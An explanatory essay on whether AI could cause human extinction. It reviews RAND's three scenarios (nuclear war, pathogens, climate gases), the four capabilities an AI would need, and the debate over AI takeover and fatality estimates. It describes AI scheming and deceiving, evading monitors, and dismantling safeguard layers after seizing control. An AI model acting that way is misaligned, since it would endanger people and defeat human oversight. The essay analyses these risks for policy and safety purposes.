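Even a blackout that led to a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Extinction is therefore a much stronger claim than catastrophe, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that it needs its own evidence. The paper distinguishes extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from a future in which people survive but permanently lose all meaningful influence over events. To end in extinction, a pathway has to get past the safeguards against catastrophe and then prevent anyone from surviving in remote places and rebuilding.

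Probably the fullest attempt to trace such pathways is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025.

### RAND's three scenarios

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes the study, which he led, working with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

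Forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. The team doubted that such estimates were useful to policymakers, so it analysed how AI might exploit three familiar threats: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals, but much more likely if they were orders of magnitude larger. Limits on warhead numbers are therefore a safeguard against extinction as well as war.

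A pandemic was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team could not rule out a deadlier pathogen, but the main obstacle to extinction would be isolated survivors. Communities would cut themselves off once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach every one of them. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave about 8 million survivors if one person in 1,000 avoided infection.

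Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could in principle make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Someone would have to produce that much without international monitors noticing, and scientists have detected far smaller releases. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer.

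RAND's report calls the climate scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but finds it unclear how AI would help bring about that scenario. The report also acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine methods, so no single method would have to kill nearly everyone.

### The four capabilities

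The team used these scenarios to identify four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. If it lacked any one of them, the attempt would fail. The safeguards against each one differ across the four domains.

| What the AI would need | Layers that oppose it | Main weakness of those layers |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Alignment training, tests for hidden aims, refusals and account checks | The cheapest alignment techniques tend to fail together |
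| Control of key physical systems | Synthesis screening, launch codes, two-person rules, separate safety systems, narrow permissions | Organisations may connect AI to these systems themselves |
| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Monitoring of AI agents, inspections, confirmation through a second channel | Reviewers may rely on the same AI |
| Survival without human maintainers | AI's dependence on people for electricity, repairs and new chips | Nobody runs this layer, and automation erodes it |

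An AI might develop the objective itself or get it from a person. Alignment training addresses the first case, and account checks and refusals address the second. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive.

To control physical systems, an AI would need either human help or robots that can do many kinds of tasks. RAND warns in separate work that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, but it thinks companies could reduce the danger by properly applying existing security practices for such machines.

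Robots are even more important for the fourth capability. The people who run power stations and data centres would be among the dead, and according to the report, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of the arguments about AI risk, includes the optimistic version of this point, which is that an AI that still needed people would die out after a collapse while some people survived.

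Estimates of how long that protection will last differ widely. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient" AI, which would have enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain itself and grow without any human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within five to ten years. According to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her, thinks it could take 50 years or longer, because robotics and self-driving cars have progressed more slowly than people expected. The performance of present robots supports his caution. GPT-6 Astra failed at most of the simple household tasks in Grover's experiment, and keeping a chip factory running is far harder.

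Guessing a probability for each of the four capabilities and multiplying the guesses would risk the multiple-stage fallacy, because the capabilities may well arrive together. An AI that could run mines and factories without people would probably also be good at persuasion.

### What if an AI already had lasting control?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns the public about extinction risks, thinks RAND overlooked the most important route. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that those who seize power usually do it by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, rather than by killing everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million people.

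The observatory argues that an AI with this kind of control could later cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

This is a serious objection to counting safeguard layers, because the count assumes that they stay in place. An AI that governments obeyed could end inspections, stop funding disease surveillance and replace power station staff with robots. It could remove the layers one by one, and people might agree to each change for reasons that seemed sensible. Even the fourth capability, which looks remote today, could come after the takeover, if the AI directed people to build the necessary factories.

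Any layer that remains also becomes more likely to fail at some point as time passes. A layer with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a century and a 99% chance in five centuries. Defenders who had lost control could not respond to the failed attempts before then.

Readers of the observatory's post objected that it had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of causing extinction. They also asked for a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed. The observatory only outlines how the takeover might happen, suggesting that the AI could manipulate the media, or take money from banks and hire people. Its historical example is also weaker than it looks, because the bombers had the support of an invading army. The occupation ended after five years because other countries' armies defeated the occupiers. An AI that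 controlled the whole world would face no outside army, but it would first have to gain that control.

The safeguards against a takeover are the ones that restrain AI agents now. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects people to lose control gradually, which would give them a chance to notice early signs and intervene. In a RAND exercise, a rogue AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that participants most wanted fast analysis of the AI and its cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

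Some analysts would act even earlier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places most measures against a sudden loss of control "upstream", such as halting development when a model nears dangerous levels of automated research. It also notes that discussions of this risk put less effort into concrete scenarios, which may explain why the observatory's readers found its case hard to assess.

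### Would an AI in control kill everyone?

Losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome if anyone soon builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and extinction as the likely result. Ryan Greenblatt is less pessimistic in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if AI systems seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions, the chance of extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. He also guesses that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time of such a takeover would die.

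Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but he shows how he reached the figures:

- There is a 15% chance that AI-run industry expands until it destroys what people need to live.
- Deaths during the takeover, or while the AI secures its power, add about 5%.
- An active wish to harm people adds about 4%.

Without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average is therefore 25% plus 35% of the remaining 75%, or about half.

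His largest item conflicts with the first of RAND's four requirements, that the AI have extinction as its objective. An AI that was indifferent to people could kill them all as a by-product of its industry. RAND says that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. That may well be true of the three it studied, but it does not show that every route requires intent.

The 25% figure depends mostly on whether the AI would care about people at least slightly. Keeping them alive would probably take less than a billionth of its eventual resources, so Greenblatt thinks a very weak preference would often be enough, and he gives about an 85% chance that some such motivation would exist. A reader who found the argument reasonable put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement. Levin raises a different objection in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. He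 thinks people would fight back, so a takeover would probably end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction.

An invented example shows the effect on the layered argument. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all the safeguards against direct extinction fail together, and a 1 in 100 chance that AI gains lasting control. With Greenblatt's 25%, the route through control adds 25 in 10,000 to the total, 25 times as much as the direct route. A perfect safeguard against the direct route would reduce the total by only about 4%, while halving the chance of a takeover would reduce it by nearly half.

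### Does failing to find a route show that none exists?

RAND's team examined three threats that people had already identified. The observatory sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these, and doubts that anyone can predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. RAND could not prove its hypothesis however many unconvincing scenarios it examined, though a single convincing one would have disproved it.

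A failed search for a route to extinction is some evidence that none exists. Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that a workable route exists, and that a team like RAND's would find such a route half the time. If the team finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 18%. If the team would find it only one time in ten, their estimate should fall only to about 28%. How reassuring the study is therefore depends on how well people can imagine what a more capable AI would do, and the two camps disagree about that.

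The appeal to unknown methods also has a weakness, because no result could count against it. The observatory admits that calculations would do little to prove or disprove its scenario. One of its readers pointed out that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. Some safeguards, such as isolating an AI, restricting its permissions or cutting its power, also work without anyone knowing what it was planning, whereas DNA screening depends on recognising the threat.

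### If the threshold is mass death

The survey by Saeri and colleagues uses a threshold of a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000. Reaching that threshold would take far fewer failures than causing extinction, because most of RAND's four requirements do not apply.

| What RAND says extinction needs | Does mass death need it? |
|---|---|
| The objective | No. A false warning could cause a nuclear war that nobody wanted |
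| Control of physical systems | Not always. The AI could mislead or advise people who already have access |
| Persuasion and concealment | Only until the harm begins, and not at all in an accident |
| Survival without maintainers | No |

In the pathogen scenario, isolated communities are the main obstacle to extinction, but they would not prevent millions of deaths elsewhere. The difference between catastrophe and extinction is clearest in RAND's assessment of nuclear war. The observatory notes that RAND treats the deception of leaders and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks that could lead to nuclear use. RAND does not class them as extinction risks, because it expects people to survive one nuclear winter.

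Older forecasts show a similar gap. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people) within a five-year period and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. Superforecasters gave 2% and 0.4%. Both groups thus considered the smaller catastrophe four or five times as likely as extinction.

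The two thresholds are not completely separate. RAND's report warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so a catastrophe that people survived could still lead to extinction later. If Levin is right, an AI takeover may also have few intermediate outcomes, and the extra layers between mass death and extinction would offer less protection than they do against a pandemic.

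Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. All four would help at either threshold, whether or not AI was the cause. He opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people should not give up benefits they value to avoid a highly uncertain disaster. The observatory calls RAND's approach "wait and see" and considers it irresponsible. If lasting control is the main danger, arms reductions and disease surveillance would do little to prevent it, and an AI that had gained control could reverse both.
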